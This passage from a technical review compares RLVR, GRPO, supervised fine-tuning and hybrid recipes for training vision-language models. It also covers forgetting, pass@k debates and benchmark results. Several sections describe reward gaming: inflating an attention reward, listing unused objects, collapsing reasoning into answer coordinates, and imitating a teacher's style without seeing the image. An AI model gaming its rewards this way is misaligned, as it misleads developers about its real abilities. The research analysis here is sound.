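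Some decline in attention to the image is inevitable as the response gets longer. If a model spread its attention evenly, an image of 256 visual tokens with a 44-token question would receive 85% of it at first, but only 20% after 1,000 tokens of reasoning. Wrong answers showed larger declines than right ones, which suggests that the measure is informative, but harder questions could also explain this by producing both longer answers and more errors.

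Remember-R1 adds three rewards to the usual check of the final answer. The first is for mentioning things that are visible in the image, with more credit for mentions later in the answer. The second is for keeping attention on the image:

$$r_{\text{mem}} = 1 + (\mu_{\text{end}} - \mu_{\text{start}}),$$

where $\mu_{\text{start}}$ and $\mu_{\text{end}}$ are the average shares of attention in the first and last parts of the answer. The third is for directing that attention to the regions that matter for the question. The training data therefore needs keywords and boxes for every image, which another VLM supplied and people checked.

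GRPO on final answers alone raised Qwen2.5-VL-3B's MathVista score from 51.9% to 60.2%, and adding the extra rewards raised it to 65.5%. The corresponding RealWorldQA scores were 65.2%, 64.8% and 65.9%, so the extra rewards helped reasoning about images much more than perception of everyday scenes. A model could also exploit these rewards. It could raise $r_{\text{mem}}$ by attending less to the image at the start, or earn the first reward by listing objects it doesn't use.

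### Does RLVR add ability or only make it easier to reach?

Critics have called RLVR shallow too. Yue, Chen and colleagues (2025) argue in *Does Reinforcement Learning Really Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs* that it makes the model more likely to produce solutions it could already find but doesn't add new ones.

Their main measure is pass@k, the share of questions that a model solves at least once in $k$ attempts. For a question that the model solves with probability $p$ each time,

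$$\text{pass@}k = 1-(1-p)^k.$$

Suppose a starting model solves question A 10% of the time and question B 2% of the time, and RLVR raises its success rate on A to 90% but lowers its rate on B to zero. Average accuracy on one attempt rises from 6% to 45%. But with 256 attempts at each question, the starting model almost certainly solves both, while the trained model can solve only A.

Yue and colleagues found that RLVR-trained models did better than their starting models with one attempt, but the starting models overtook them as the number of attempts grew. This held in maths, programming and visual reasoning. For visual reasoning, they tested Qwen2.5-VL-7B. On one maths benchmark, a 32-billion-parameter starting model solved about 9% more of the problems than its RLVR-trained version in 128 attempts.

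With so many attempts, some correct answers could be lucky guesses, so the researchers read the starting model's solutions to the hardest school maths questions it had answered correctly. For 24 of the 25 questions, at least one solution was valid. A perplexity analysis also suggested that the starting models could already have produced the trained models' reasoning. By contrast, SFT on solutions from a stronger model let student models solve new problems.

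On this evidence, RLVR resembles alignment under the LIMA hypothesis, since both mostly make the model's existing abilities easier to use. This still helps, because a correct solution that appears in 2% of attempts is of little use unless something can identify it.

The jigsaw experiment is a strong counterexample to Yue and colleagues' argument. RLVR raised the share of puzzles solved by the 3- and 7-billion-parameter versions of Qwen2.5-VL from 0% to 66% and 75%, respectively. The starting models are very unlikely to have solved the puzzles with more attempts, as the argument would require. Even larger models had done no better than guessing, and 256 random guesses would include the right order only 0.07% of the time. Training probably succeeded because the reward gave partial credit. The models may well have already been able to compare two edges, but not to combine such comparisons into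 a solution.

In 2026, Shen and colleagues found that RLVR raised pass@64 on logic puzzles and cryptarithms (sums in which each letter stands for a digit) but lowered it on maths and coding. The starting model's accuracy was only 6.5% on the logic puzzles and about 0.5% on the cryptarithms, so it had more room to discover new solutions there. Replay raised pass@64 in every case. Some of the narrowing that Yue and colleagues observed may therefore be due to forgetting during training, which developers can reduce, rather than a fixed limit of RLVR.

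*Curriculum Reinforcement Learning Can Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs* (2026) describes another way past the limit. The method uses repeated sampling to find problems that a model can barely solve or can't solve, adds a teacher's guidance on those problems, and then applies reinforcement learning. This raised both pass@1 and pass@256 for Qwen, Llama and DeepSeek models. Because the new reasoning came from a teacher, the result fits Yue and colleagues' view that the model needs outside help. The jigsaw result is better evidence that RLVR can build an ability by itself.

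### When the check gives no useful signal

GRPO learns nothing when every rollout fails, and the cryptarithm run shows that this can happen across a whole dataset during training. Qwen2.5-3B largely stopped improving within 150 steps, as the share of training puzzles with both correct and incorrect rollouts dropped to zero. On held-out puzzles, its final score was 31.8% whether it had one attempt or 64, so it solved each puzzle either almost every time or never. Once it had forgotten how to solve a puzzle, it no longer produced correct answers to learn from. Replay kept earlier successes in the training data, and accuracy rose to 58.6%.

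Partial credit can also preserve a training signal, but someone has to design it for each task. For the grid routes, Luo and colleagues rewarded each correct step during training, although the test counted only complete routes. They also deducted half a point from answers under 20 words, because models otherwise tended to stop reasoning.

RLVR also takes a lot of compute, because it has to generate rollouts and can need many more steps than SFT, as it did in the jigsaw experiment. Luo and colleagues used eight GPUs for every RLVR run but two for SFT on their two smaller models. Even the short run by Phan and colleagues required 32,000 rollouts, at 64 per step.

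Phan and colleagues give translation, summarisation and captioning as examples of tasks with no simple check. An image can have many good captions, and comparing a model's caption with a reference would penalise most of them. RECAP keeps the SFT loss for such data.

### Right answers from wrong perception

Even a reliable check of the final answer can reward bad perception. Suppose a model misses one of the seven cyclists in the photograph and counts another twice. It answers 7 and earns the full reward, and GRPO then makes every token of that rollout more likely, including the description of a cyclist who isn't there. Over many photographs, such errors should usually lead to wrong answers and so become less likely, but a blind guess on a multiple-choice question with four options still earns the reward a quarter of the time.

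A model can use an image without describing anything in it in its written reasoning. Luo and colleagues show an example in which a model trained with GSPO correctly solves a three-piece puzzle. Its reasoning lists "the three parts" and "the three images" and gives an order, but never mentions anything in the photograph. The model solved 88% of these puzzles at that stage, far above chance, so it was getting information from the picture.

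A format reward doesn't fix this. Phan and colleagues examined training that rewarded written reasoning on object-finding questions and found that the reasoning shrank from several hundred characters to almost nothing. In one late rollout, the model wrote the box's coordinates in the space for reasoning and then repeated them as its answer.

Chen, Xu and colleagues come closest to rewarding perception directly, but a model can attend to the right region without recognising what is there. They also don't report how often correct answers rely on a false description of the image. Researchers could measure this by having people check each visual claim in a sample of correct answers from before and after RLVR.

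## Can the two methods be combined, or supervised fine-tuning repaired?

RLVR can't begin until the model produces some answers that earn a reward. SFT can teach it to do so, which is why most developers run SFT first and reinforcement learning afterwards. But reinforcement learning may not repair the damage from SFT. Several groups have tried to merge the two stages, add another stage between them, or limit the damage from SFT.

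### Why supervised fine-tuning usually comes first

One reason to use SFT before reinforcement learning is to teach the model the required output format. *EmbodyAgent* (2026) trains an open-weight VLM with 9 billion parameters to act by writing an explanation followed by a program. Before fine-tuning, the model failed to meet the format requirements in all 100 held-out situations, so no output would have earned a reward in reinforcement learning. After ten passes of SFT, its outputs were valid and reinforcement learning could start.

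A detailed prompt can sometimes do the same job. In *ViSurf*, Liu, Chen and colleagues (2026) trained Qwen2.5-VL-7B to locate the object that a question implies, and a separate model then outlined it. RLVR reached an average IoU of 66.0% when the prompt specified the output format and zero when it didn't.

SFT can also supply correct answers that the model rarely gives. In another test, some descriptions refer to an object that isn't in the picture, and the model should say so. The starting model did this in 1.8% of these cases. RLVR alone lowered the figure to 0.0% and SFT alone raised it to 3.3%, but SFT followed by RLVR raised it to 52.1%. SFT probably made the right response common enough among the rollouts for RLVR to reinforce it, although the small gain from SFT alone is only weak evidence for this.

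Recent technical reports describe the same order, often with a stage in between, as in Qwen3-VL. *Muse Glimmer 30B* (2026), the report on a model for personal devices, lists SFT, then on-policy distillation (distillation on text the student model generates), then reinforcement learning. The Muse developers limit SFT to about one pass over each dataset to keep the model's outputs varied, which also helps later RLVR.

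### What the order can cost

In *Beyond SFT-to-RL*, Wang, Huang and colleagues (2026) trained two sizes of Qwen3-VL in the usual order, first fine-tuning each model on about 1.37 million solutions from Google's Gemini models and then applying GRPO. The averages below cover seven benchmarks.

| Model and test | Start | After SFT | After SFT and GRPO |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4B, average | 59.7 | 56.8 | 61.8 |
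| 8B, average | 63.3 | 58.1 | 63.3 |
| 8B, MathVision | 43.7 | 32.6 | 37.1 |
| 8B, WeMath | 71.7 | 73.4 | 79.7 |
| 8B, MMMU | 65.6 | 56.3 | 62.6 |

After both stages, the larger model's average had returned to its starting level. It had gained 8 points on WeMath and lost 6.6 on MathVision, another maths benchmark. Wang and colleagues argue that SFT harms a stronger model more because it replaces abilities the model already had, but two model sizes are weak evidence for a trend. Their baselines also omit GRPO applied directly to the starting model, so the table can't show whether SFT helped or harmed the final result.

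### Five combinations that did not add up

Chen, Yu and colleagues (2025) made that comparison with Qwen2.5-VL-7B in *The Synergy Dilemma of Long-CoT SFT and RL*, where "long-CoT" means long written reasoning. They first trained a Qwen2.5-VL model to reason at length, using 1,000 text problems that DeepSeek-R1 had solved. This model then answered each of 34,000 questions with images eight times, and they kept the shortest correct answer to each for SFT. They used the same questions for GRPO.

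The benchmark questions fell into five levels of difficulty, based on how often the starting model solved them in 16 attempts. SFT lowered accuracy on the easiest level but helped more as questions got harder, and it beat GRPO on the hardest one or two levels. GRPO improved accuracy at every level. The SFT model's answers were more than ten times as long. On MathVision it wrote "wait" 249,091 times, while the starting model and the GRPO model never did. This habit seems to have helped on hard questions and distracted the model on easy ones.

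The researchers then tried to get both benefits in five ways.

| Training | How it works | MathVision | MMStar | Average of five tests |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | – | 26.1 | 63.2 | 50.3 |
| SFT | – | 29.7 | 60.8 | 51.4 |
| GRPO | – | 29.0 | 66.5 | 55.1 |
| Two-stage | SFT, then GRPO | 29.3 | 60.9 | 51.4 |
| Interleaved | SFT on questions with no correct rollout, GRPO on the rest | 29.2 | 64.3 | 53.6 |
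| Progressive | GRPO, with hints from a reference solution on hard questions, gradually withdrawn | 29.8 | 65.9 | 54.9 |
| Data mixing | SFT on the GRPO model's correct answers, plus long solutions to questions it never solved | 29.2 | 62.7 | 54.0 |
| Merging | Average of the two models' parameters, 25% from SFT | 29.6 | 66.2 | 54.3 |

No combination beat GRPO alone on average. Progressive training came within 0.2 points of it and scored slightly higher on MathVision, the hardest of the five tests. Data mixing also came fairly close, which fits the finding by Shenfeld and colleagues that SFT works well when the training answers come from a model trained by reinforcement learning.

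The usual two-stage order, SFT then GRPO, did worst, with an average no higher than after SFT alone. Shortening SFT to one pass didn't help. GRPO also needed a much higher limit on answer length after SFT. Early in training, a 4,000-token limit cut off a fifth of the answers, and training then crashed.

Yu and colleagues, by contrast, found that SFT on solutions in the student's own style slightly improved the same model's later GRPO result. Chen, Yu and colleagues also got different results from different solutions to the same 1,000 text problems. SFT averaged 52.5% with DeepSeek-R1's solutions but 48.7% with Gemini 2.0's. The "dilemma" may therefore apply to long reasoning in an unfamiliar style more than to SFT in general.

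### Does reinforcement learning restore what was lost?

Jin, Luan and colleagues (2025), in *RL Fine-Tuning Heals OOD Forgetting in SFT*, returned to the card game in which the value of face cards changes at test time. They described the cards in text and saved the model at many points during SFT. Accuracy under the training rule kept rising, but accuracy under the new rule peaked early and then fell. An earlier draft, *RL Is Neither a Panacea Nor a Mirage* (Jin, Lv and colleagues, 2025), gives these scores under the new rule:

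| Model | Early peak in SFT | End of SFT | After reinforcement learning |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.2-Vision-11B | 17.5% | 9.0% | 15.4% |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 19.7% | 17.1% | 19.7% |

Reinforcement learning recovered 75% of the performance Llama had lost and all of what Qwen had lost, but neither model exceeded its earlier peak. (The draft gives 85% for Llama, which doesn't follow from its scores.) This suggests that part of RLVR's gain over a model at the end of SFT is performance that stopping SFT earlier would have preserved. But the test had only 234 hands, and Qwen's entire decline and recovery amounts to six of them. The peak is also the highest of many noisy measurements, so it is probably an overestimate.

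Recovery depended on when reinforcement learning began. Llama recovered only when it began between checkpoints 420 and 1,200, where the model solved roughly 40% to 80% of hands under the training rule. Jin and colleagues attribute this to the balance of successes and failures among the rollouts. With GRPO on Qwen, accuracy under the new rule rose from 14.1% to 19.7% when starting from checkpoint 800, but fell from 18.0% to 8.6% when starting from checkpoint 1,300.

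They also ran a broader test of SFT on long reasoning followed by reinforcement learning on maths. Across six other text benchmarks, Qwen2.5-7B's average fell from 55.3% to 51.1% after SFT, then recovered to 54.6%. Here the "early peak" was the starting model, so the figures measure ordinary forgetting. The recovery was uneven. The MMLU-Pro score ended about four points above its original level, while instruction following dropped from 61.4% to 52.1% and recovered only to 52.3%. The 3-billion-parameter version recovered just over a third of the drop in its average score.

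All these experiments used text, and the most detailed ones covered a single card game. They support the idea that reinforcement learning can restore lost abilities, but they don't show that it always does, or that restoring abilities is all it can do. In the jigsaw experiment, it added new ones.

### Putting the reference answer among the rollouts

*ViSurf* replaces the two stages with one. For each question, the model writes $G$ rollouts as in GRPO, and the reference answer $a^*$ joins the group as an extra member. Its advantage is

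$$\hat{A}_{a^*} = \frac{r(a^*) - \text{mean}(r(a^*), r_1,\dots,r_G)}{\text{std}(r(a^*), r_1,\dots,r_G)}.$$

Suppose a photograph shows seven cyclists and all four rollouts give a wrong number. GRPO would provide no training signal, because every reward is zero. Adding the reference answer to the group makes the rewards 1, 0, 0, 0 and 0, with a mean of 0.2 and a standard deviation of 0.4. The reference gets an advantage of +2 and each wrong rollout gets −0.5. Dividing by the group size of five makes the update on the reference an ordinary SFT step with a weight of 0.4.

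If a rollout already does as well as the reference, the method sets the reference's reward to the average of the rollouts' rewards. The reference's advantage is then zero, which leaves only the reinforcement learning update. (The average comes from Liu and colleagues' conference slides. The paper's text has the highest reward instead, but only the average gives zero.) SFT therefore applies mainly where the model fails, and fades out as the model improves.

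The researchers also rewrote each reference in the model's preferred format, down to the spaces between coordinates, and gave the references no reward for reasoning, since they contained none. Without the reformatting, accuracy at recognising absent objects fell from 57.1% to 40.2%. Without the averaging rule, the MathVista score was 66.8%, below the starting model's 68.2%.

The next table covers four of the training tasks or domains, then two tests of old abilities that received no training.

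| Test | Start | SFT | RLVR | SFT, then RLVR | ViSurf |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Objects implied by a question (ReasonSeg) | 52.1 | 60.3 | 63.2 | 55.2 | 65.0 |
| Using a computer screen (OmniACT) | 60.4 | 55.4 | 65.5 | 64.5 | 65.6 |
| Factory defects (RealIAD) | 50.1 | 65.5 | 50.0 | 66.9 | 69.3 |
| Visual maths (MathVista) | 68.2 | 68.3 | 71.2 | 68.5 | 71.6 |
| Questions on charts (ChartQA) | 83.8 | 80.8 | 86.7 | 85.0 | 87.4 |
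| Questions on documents (DocVQA) | 94.9 | 89.6 | 95.0 | 92.9 | 95.0 |

On factory defects, where a score of 50 is chance, the model learned nothing from RLVR alone and improved only when reference answers were added. On tasks the model could already do fairly well, *ViSurf* was only slightly better than RLVR.

SFT lowered the document score by 5.3 points even at a learning rate of $10^{-6}$, which had removed most of the forgetting in the ImageNet experiments. A low learning rate evidently does not always prevent forgetting. RLVR applied afterward recovered more than half of that loss and raised the chart score above its starting level. *ViSurf* kept both abilities, and each step took 22.9 seconds, compared with 22.7 for RLVR and 9.0 for SFT. It needs both a reference answer and an automatic check.

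### Adding a stage between the two

Wang and colleagues keep the two stages but put another between them, in a method they call PRISM. After SFT, the model writes its own answers, each with a description of the image and a chain of reasoning. A second model, the discriminator, learns to tell these answers from Gemini's. One part of it, $D_v$, scores the description $c$ and another, $D_r$, scores the reasoning $t$, which gives the reward

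$$r = \alpha D_v(x,c) + (1-\alpha) D_r(x,t).$$

Each part of the discriminator trains on pairs of answers, one from Gemini ($a^+$) and one from the model ($a^-$), with the loss

$$-\log\sigma\big(D(a^+) - D(a^-)\big).$$

The loss is 0.69 when the two answers score the same and 0.13 when Gemini's leads by 2. The model trains with GRPO to earn higher scores, while the discriminator keeps adapting to its new answers. This form of on-policy distillation needs only the teacher's text, which matters because Google doesn't release Gemini's token probabilities. This stage has no KL penalty because it is meant to move the model away from its state after SFT. After 500 steps, ordinary RLVR begins on about 2,000 problems that the model solves 20% to 80% of the time.

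The extra stage hardly changed accuracy by itself, but it improved the results after GRPO. Average accuracy then reached 66.2% for the 4-billion-parameter model and 69.3% for the larger one, 4.4 and 6.0 points higher than with SFT followed by GRPO, even though the researchers had given that baseline extra steps to match. With DAPO instead of GRPO, the gains were 3.1 and 3.7 points.

Most of the gain depended on giving the discriminator the image as well as the text. With a text-only discriminator, the smaller model averaged 62.3%, only half a point more than without the extra stage. Wang and colleagues call this "parrot alignment", because the model learns to sound like Gemini without describing what is in the image. This is an example of superficial alignment, and it arose under on-policy training. Skipping SFT was far worse, at 49.4%, because the discriminator could tell the model's answers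 from Gemini's too easily to give useful feedback.

PRISM moves the model towards Gemini rather than back towards its starting point, so it isn't designed to recover old abilities. The final scores on MMMU were slightly above those of the starting models, but the seven benchmarks mostly test reasoning and provide little evidence about skills such as locating objects.

### Shortening hints for specialised subjects

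For tasks without an exact check, such as medical reports and captions, *Reinforced Curriculum Pre-Alignment for Domain-Adaptive VLMs* (Yan, Yang and colleagues, 2026) compares the model's text with a reference, using a score that combines similarity of meaning, logical consistency and overlap in the things named. An answer earns +1 if its score is above a threshold and −1 if it is below. Other trained models supply parts of this score, so it is less dependable than an exact match.

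To produce some good answers early on, the method gives the model the beginning of the reference and asks for the rest. At step $s$ of $S$, the number of tokens it supplies is

$$k(s) = \max\left(0,\ 1-\frac{\sigma s}{S}\right)|a^*|.$$

The paper sets $\sigma = 16$, so the hint covers the whole answer at first, half of it after 1/32 of the steps, and none after 1/16. The similarity threshold rises from 0.7 to 0.8 over the same period. The method also gives more weight to questions the model often gets wrong and applies a KL penalty throughout.

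Yan and colleagues trained Qwen2.5-VL-7B separately on photo captions, geometry and chest X-rays. The table covers captions and X-rays. CIDEr and BLEU-1 measure how closely the wording matches human references. Each MMMU column shows the model's general ability after training on the task to its left. "RL" is their variant of GRPO with the similarity reward.

| Training | Captions (CIDEr) | MMMU | X-ray reports (BLEU-1) | MMMU |
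|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.23 | 51.2% | 0.12 | 51.2% |
| Full SFT | 1.02 | 42.4% | 0.34 | 41.1% |
| SFT with a KL penalty | 0.77 | 49.7% | 0.27 | 47.1% |
| RL only | 0.32 | 51.0% | 0.12 | 50.4% |
| SFT for a tenth of a pass, then RL | 0.68 | 48.1% | 0.27 | 47.4% |
| SFT for one pass, then RL | 0.99 | 45.2% | 0.34 | 43.1% |
| Curriculum pre-alignment | 0.98 | 52.8% | 0.33 | 50.1% |

The new method nearly matched full SFT on the new task and kept general ability close to its starting level. RL after SFT didn't restore the general ability lost during SFT, even when SFT used only a tenth of the data. On captions, one pass of SFT followed by RL left instruction following at 41.2%, compared with 70.4% before training and 73.3% with the curriculum.

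The gains on captions partly reflect a change in style. The starting model could already describe photographs, and its CIDEr score was low largely because its descriptions were written differently from the short human captions. Matching the words of an X-ray report also doesn't show that the diagnosis is right. Hints resemble the progressive method in *The Synergy Dilemma*, which failed to beat GRPO on maths. They seem most useful where RL alone makes almost no progress, as happened here on X-rays.

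### Using the fine-tuned model as an adviser

Tang, Hua and colleagues (2026), in *SFT-as-Context Mitigates Forgetting in Supervised Fine-Tuning*, leave the forgetting in the fine-tuned model uncorrected and change how the model is used. The fine-tuned model answers the question first. The model from before fine-tuning then receives the question and this answer, with instructions to treat the answer as helpful unless it contains concrete errors, and writes the final response.

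They tested this on 19 pairs of text models. The table gives averages for some of the tasks.

| Fine-tuned on | Test | Parent | Fine-tuned | Parent with advice |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Maths | Competition maths (AIME 2024) | 11.3 | 56.0 | 53.8 |
| Maths | Following instructions (IFEval) | 71.3 | 52.7 | 69.8 |
| Coding | Programming (LiveCodeBench) | 20.1 | 55.5 | 53.4 |
| Coding | Questions in conversation (CoQA) | 95.9 | 62.2 | 93.1 |
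| Nutrition in English | Replying in the user's language | 77.3 | 1.9 | 73.7 |

The paper summarises such results as the share of the gap between the two models that the combination closes. On AIME, that share is (53.8 − 11.3) / (56.0 − 11.3), or 95%. On average across the tasks, the combination kept 92% of the gains from fine-tuning and recovered 94% of the losses.

The method needs no training and works with models that developers offer only through an interface. Advice from a fine-tuned 4-billion-parameter Qwen3 reduced the nutrition error of Google's Gemini 3.5 Flash from 17.4 to 14.1. But a developer has to run both models for every question, and a parent that is weak in a subject may fail to detect mistakes in the advice. The approach should suit VLMs, since the parent could process the image itself, but a confident false description from the fine-tuned model might lead it to a wrong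 answer.

### Changing supervised fine-tuning itself

Replaying old examples helped VLMs much more in Phan and colleagues' experiments than in Lai and colleagues'. Yan and colleagues point out that privacy, storage and licensing often rule out replay, and the original training data for most open models isn't public.

Easy questions can serve a similar purpose in RLVR. When Chen, Yu and colleagues removed questions that the starting model always answered correctly, GRPO's average fell from 55.1% to 52.8%. Every rollout on such a question has zero advantage, but the KL penalty still discourages the model from changing its answers. Recipes that drop both the penalty and the easy questions, such as *DAPO*, lose this protection.

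Jin and colleagues tried to make SFT avoid sensitive directions in the model's parameters. One can write any weight matrix as $W = U\Sigma V^\top$, where $U$ and $V$ hold directions and $\Sigma$ their strengths. Resetting the strengths after training made almost no difference to accuracy, while resetting the directions changed it a lot. They therefore removed from each gradient $G$ the part that would disturb the $k$ strongest directions:

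$$\tilde{G} = (I-U_kU_k^\top)\,G\,(I-V_kV_k^\top).$$

On the card game, accuracy under the new rule at checkpoint 800 was 11.5% with this protection and 6.0% without it. By checkpoint 1,200, the figures were 7.7% and 4.7%, so the protection slowed the loss but did not stop it. Layer-selective training, LoRA and weight interpolation also limit how SFT changes the parameters, and some of them have much stronger results in VLMs.

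On-policy self-distillation changes the training text as well. It gives feedback on every token of a rollout, whereas RLVR's signal is sparse, as *Self-Boosting Vision-Language Models with Noisy Student On-Policy Self-Distillation* (2026) points out. For a rollout $a$, the loss is

$$\sum_t D\big(\pi_\theta(\cdot\mid x,a_{<t}),\ \pi_{\text{teacher}}(\cdot\mid x',a_{<t})\big),$$

where the teacher is a copy of the model, $x'$ is its version of the prompt, which can include the reference answer, and $D$ is a measure of difference, such as the KL divergence in one direction or the other. Suppose the student writes a careful description of the cyclists but counts six. GRPO would lower the probability of every token in that rollout. A teacher that knows the answer is seven would agree with most of the description and disagree strongly at the number.

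*OWLET* (2026), which trains VLMs on video, sets up a comparison of this method with GRPO and with SFT on reasoning generated by a much larger Qwen model. The evidence on forgetting comes from text models. Joshi and colleagues found that self-distillation beat SFT on the hardest task, but Piskorz and colleagues found that training on the student's own text gave no protection against forgetting at a high learning rate.

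### Choosing between the methods

The results below come from different models and tasks, so they describe each method's strengths but don't rank them.

| Method | New skill | Old abilities | Compute | What it needs |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SFT, then RLVR | Good when the model rarely succeeds at first | Partly recovered, sometimes hardly at all | Two stages | Reference answers and a check |
| ViSurf | Better than SFT, RLVR or both in turn | Kept on charts and documents | About the same per step as RLVR | Reference answers and a check |
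| PRISM | 3 to 6 points above SFT, then RLVR | Average above the starting model | An extra stage and a second model to train | Detailed reference reasoning and a check |
| Curriculum pre-alignment | Close to full SFT | Close to the starting model | 56% more time per step than GRPO | Reference text and a similarity score |
| SFT-as-context | About 92% of the SFT gain | About 94% of the loss recovered | No training, two answers per question | A fine-tuned model and its parent |
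| Replay | Depends on the main method | Best for skills in the replayed data | Extra examples | Old data or a substitute |
| Self-distillation | Ahead of SFT on a hard text task | Depends on the learning rate | Rollouts and a teacher's probabilities | A better-informed teacher, but no check |

A developer with short reference answers and a reliable way to check the model's output could reasonably start with *ViSurf*, which needs only slightly more resources than RLVR. Curriculum pre-alignment and self-distillation are better suited to reports and captions, which can't be checked exactly. Someone who already has a fine-tuned model and can't retrain it could try SFT-as-context. Before adopting any of the more complicated recipes, it would be worth comparing them with SFT run at several learning rates and stopped at several points, using old tasks as well as new ones.
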